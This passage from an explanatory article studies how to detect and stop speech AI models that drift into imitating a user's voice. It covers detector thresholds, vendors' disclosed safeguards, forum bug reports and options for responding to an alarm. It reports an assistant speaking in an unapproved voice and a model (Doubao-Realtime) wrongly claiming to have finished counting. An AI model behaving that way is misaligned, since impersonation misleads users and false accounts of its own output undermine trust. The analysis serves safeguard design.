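Here σ is the spread of the similarity scores, and Δ is the distance from the threshold to the nearer of the two groups' average scores. To guarantee less than 1% error, Δ must be about 3.5 times σ. Longer segments help by reducing σ. However, the derivation holds only if scores are rarely far from their average, and the two groups overlapped in the data. Some samples without drift scored as low as 0.77, while the lowest score with drift was 0.80.

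The detector has a more basic limitation as a safeguard for live conversation, because it works on finished recordings. It also relies on changes within the recording, so it would miss an answer spoken entirely in the user's voice. It is better suited to the GPT-4o clip, where the voice changes partway through. The noise in the difficult samples was very faint (−30 decibels, according to the researchers), so the scores don't show how the detector would perform on a copy that included motorway noise.

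### What is known about current products

OpenAI has not said whether the 2024 classifier, or a successor, runs in its current assistants. It says that GPT-Live uses predefined voices and has safeguards against imitating a real person's voice, but it doesn't describe these safeguards. In July 2026 it began to watermark supported audio from GPT-Live. A watermark helps identify a recording as synthetic afterwards, but it doesn't stop the assistant from speaking in the wrong voice.

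In the GPT-Live system card, OpenAI describes checking the assistant's output for potentially unsafe content during the conversation, but gives no figures on matching voices. Encouragingly, red teamers found that the models followed OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation even without system-level safeguards. But the card doesn't give the number of attempts, and testers could easily miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

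OpenAI also doesn't make clear whether its service for businesses checks the assistant's voice. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) says that classifiers can halt a session over harmful content, but it doesn't mention the voice. On the company's developer forum, *Voice setting not applied consistently despite correct session.update sequence* describes gpt-realtime-mini sometimes answering in a male voice, probably the preset Echo, when the developer had chosen Marin. A check against the chosen voice should have stopped this, but a check against the list of approved voices would have allowed it. One developer's report can't establish which check was running, if any.

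When Google DeepMind rates how natural its live translation sounds, it counts a voice that shifts during a session as a fault, according to the *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*. Google DeepMind also warns that the translation voice may shift after long pauses. Google describes no check that stops the wrong voice during use.

Checking the output against a list of approved voices has also become less useful. An organisation can now create up to 100 voices from text descriptions with OpenAI, and eligible customers can add 20 from recordings. xAI lets customers in most of the United States use an uploaded voice in speech-to-speech conversations, so an assistant that sounds like its user may be working as intended if the user uploaded their own voice. If a user's voice had a 0.45% chance of matching any given approved voice (the impostor rate from *Alania-2*) and matches were independent, about 4%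 of users would match at least one of ChatGPT's nine voices, and about 42% would match at least one of 120. A check should therefore compare the output only with the voice chosen for that session.

### Copying that the check misses

An assistant that keeps its preset voice but takes on the user's accent or angry tone will normally pass a speaker-similarity check, because speaker similarity largely does not measure style. Detecting this would require separate classifiers and a decision about how much style matching is welcome.

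The check also misses copies of users who sound like the preset voice. In the earlier simplified example, the user's voice had a similarity of 0.28 to the preset voice. A threshold of 0.40 would detect a perfect copy of that user, but a threshold of 0.25 would not. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces false alarms but exposes more users to undetected copying. Comparing the answer with the user's voice as well would help a little, but the developer would have to compute a voice embedding for every user, which can identify a person.

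### Responses to an alarm

Ending the conversation, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, reliably stops the wrong voice, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive than any other response does. If there are hundreds of false alarms for each correct one, that disruption matters more than how well the response handles actual copying.

If the system regenerated the answer instead of ending the conversation, a false alarm would cause only a short pause. The system would first have to delete the copied speech from the model's context, or the model might continue in the same voice. Because the model draws its tokens at random, a second attempt would often be in the correct voice, unless something in the conversation made copying likely. The developer could have the system end the conversation only when the second attempt was also flagged. With a false-alarm rate of 4.2% and independent errors, this would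 reduce false endings from 417 to about 17 per 10,000 conversations. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since whatever caused the first false alarm may also affect the second attempt.

If the user has already heard part of the answer, the assistant also needs to know where to resume. In *What Did I Just Say?*, researchers asked real-time speech systems to count from 1 to 30, interrupted them and asked which number they had reached. None answered reliably, and Doubao-Realtime sometimes said it had reached 30 when it hadn't. The app would therefore have to keep track of what it had actually played.

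Another option is to send the text of the answer to a separate synthesiser that has only the preset voice, so that the rest of the answer cannot copy the user's voice. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), GPT‑Live‑1 already supplies its response as text. But this option brings back the drawbacks of a cascade, and the synthesiser must closely match the model's version of the preset voice, or the user will hear another change of voice.

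The transcript may also differ from the speech. *Bug Report*, another post on OpenAI's forum, describes two or three occasions in about two weeks when gpt-realtime-2 spoke nonsense that didn't appear in the transcript. Reading out the transcript would remove the nonsense, but software that used the transcript to find where the speech was interrupted could resume in the wrong place.

Voice conversion, which changes the speaker of a recording but keeps the words, could avoid this problem because it works directly on the sound. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) cites a claimed delay of 71 milliseconds for StreamVC, which it describes as the best real-time system. A developer could run all of the assistant's speech through a converter set to the preset voice, so no alarm would be needed. But if the model had started to finish the user's sentence instead of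 answering it, the converter would correct the voice and leave the wrong words unchanged.
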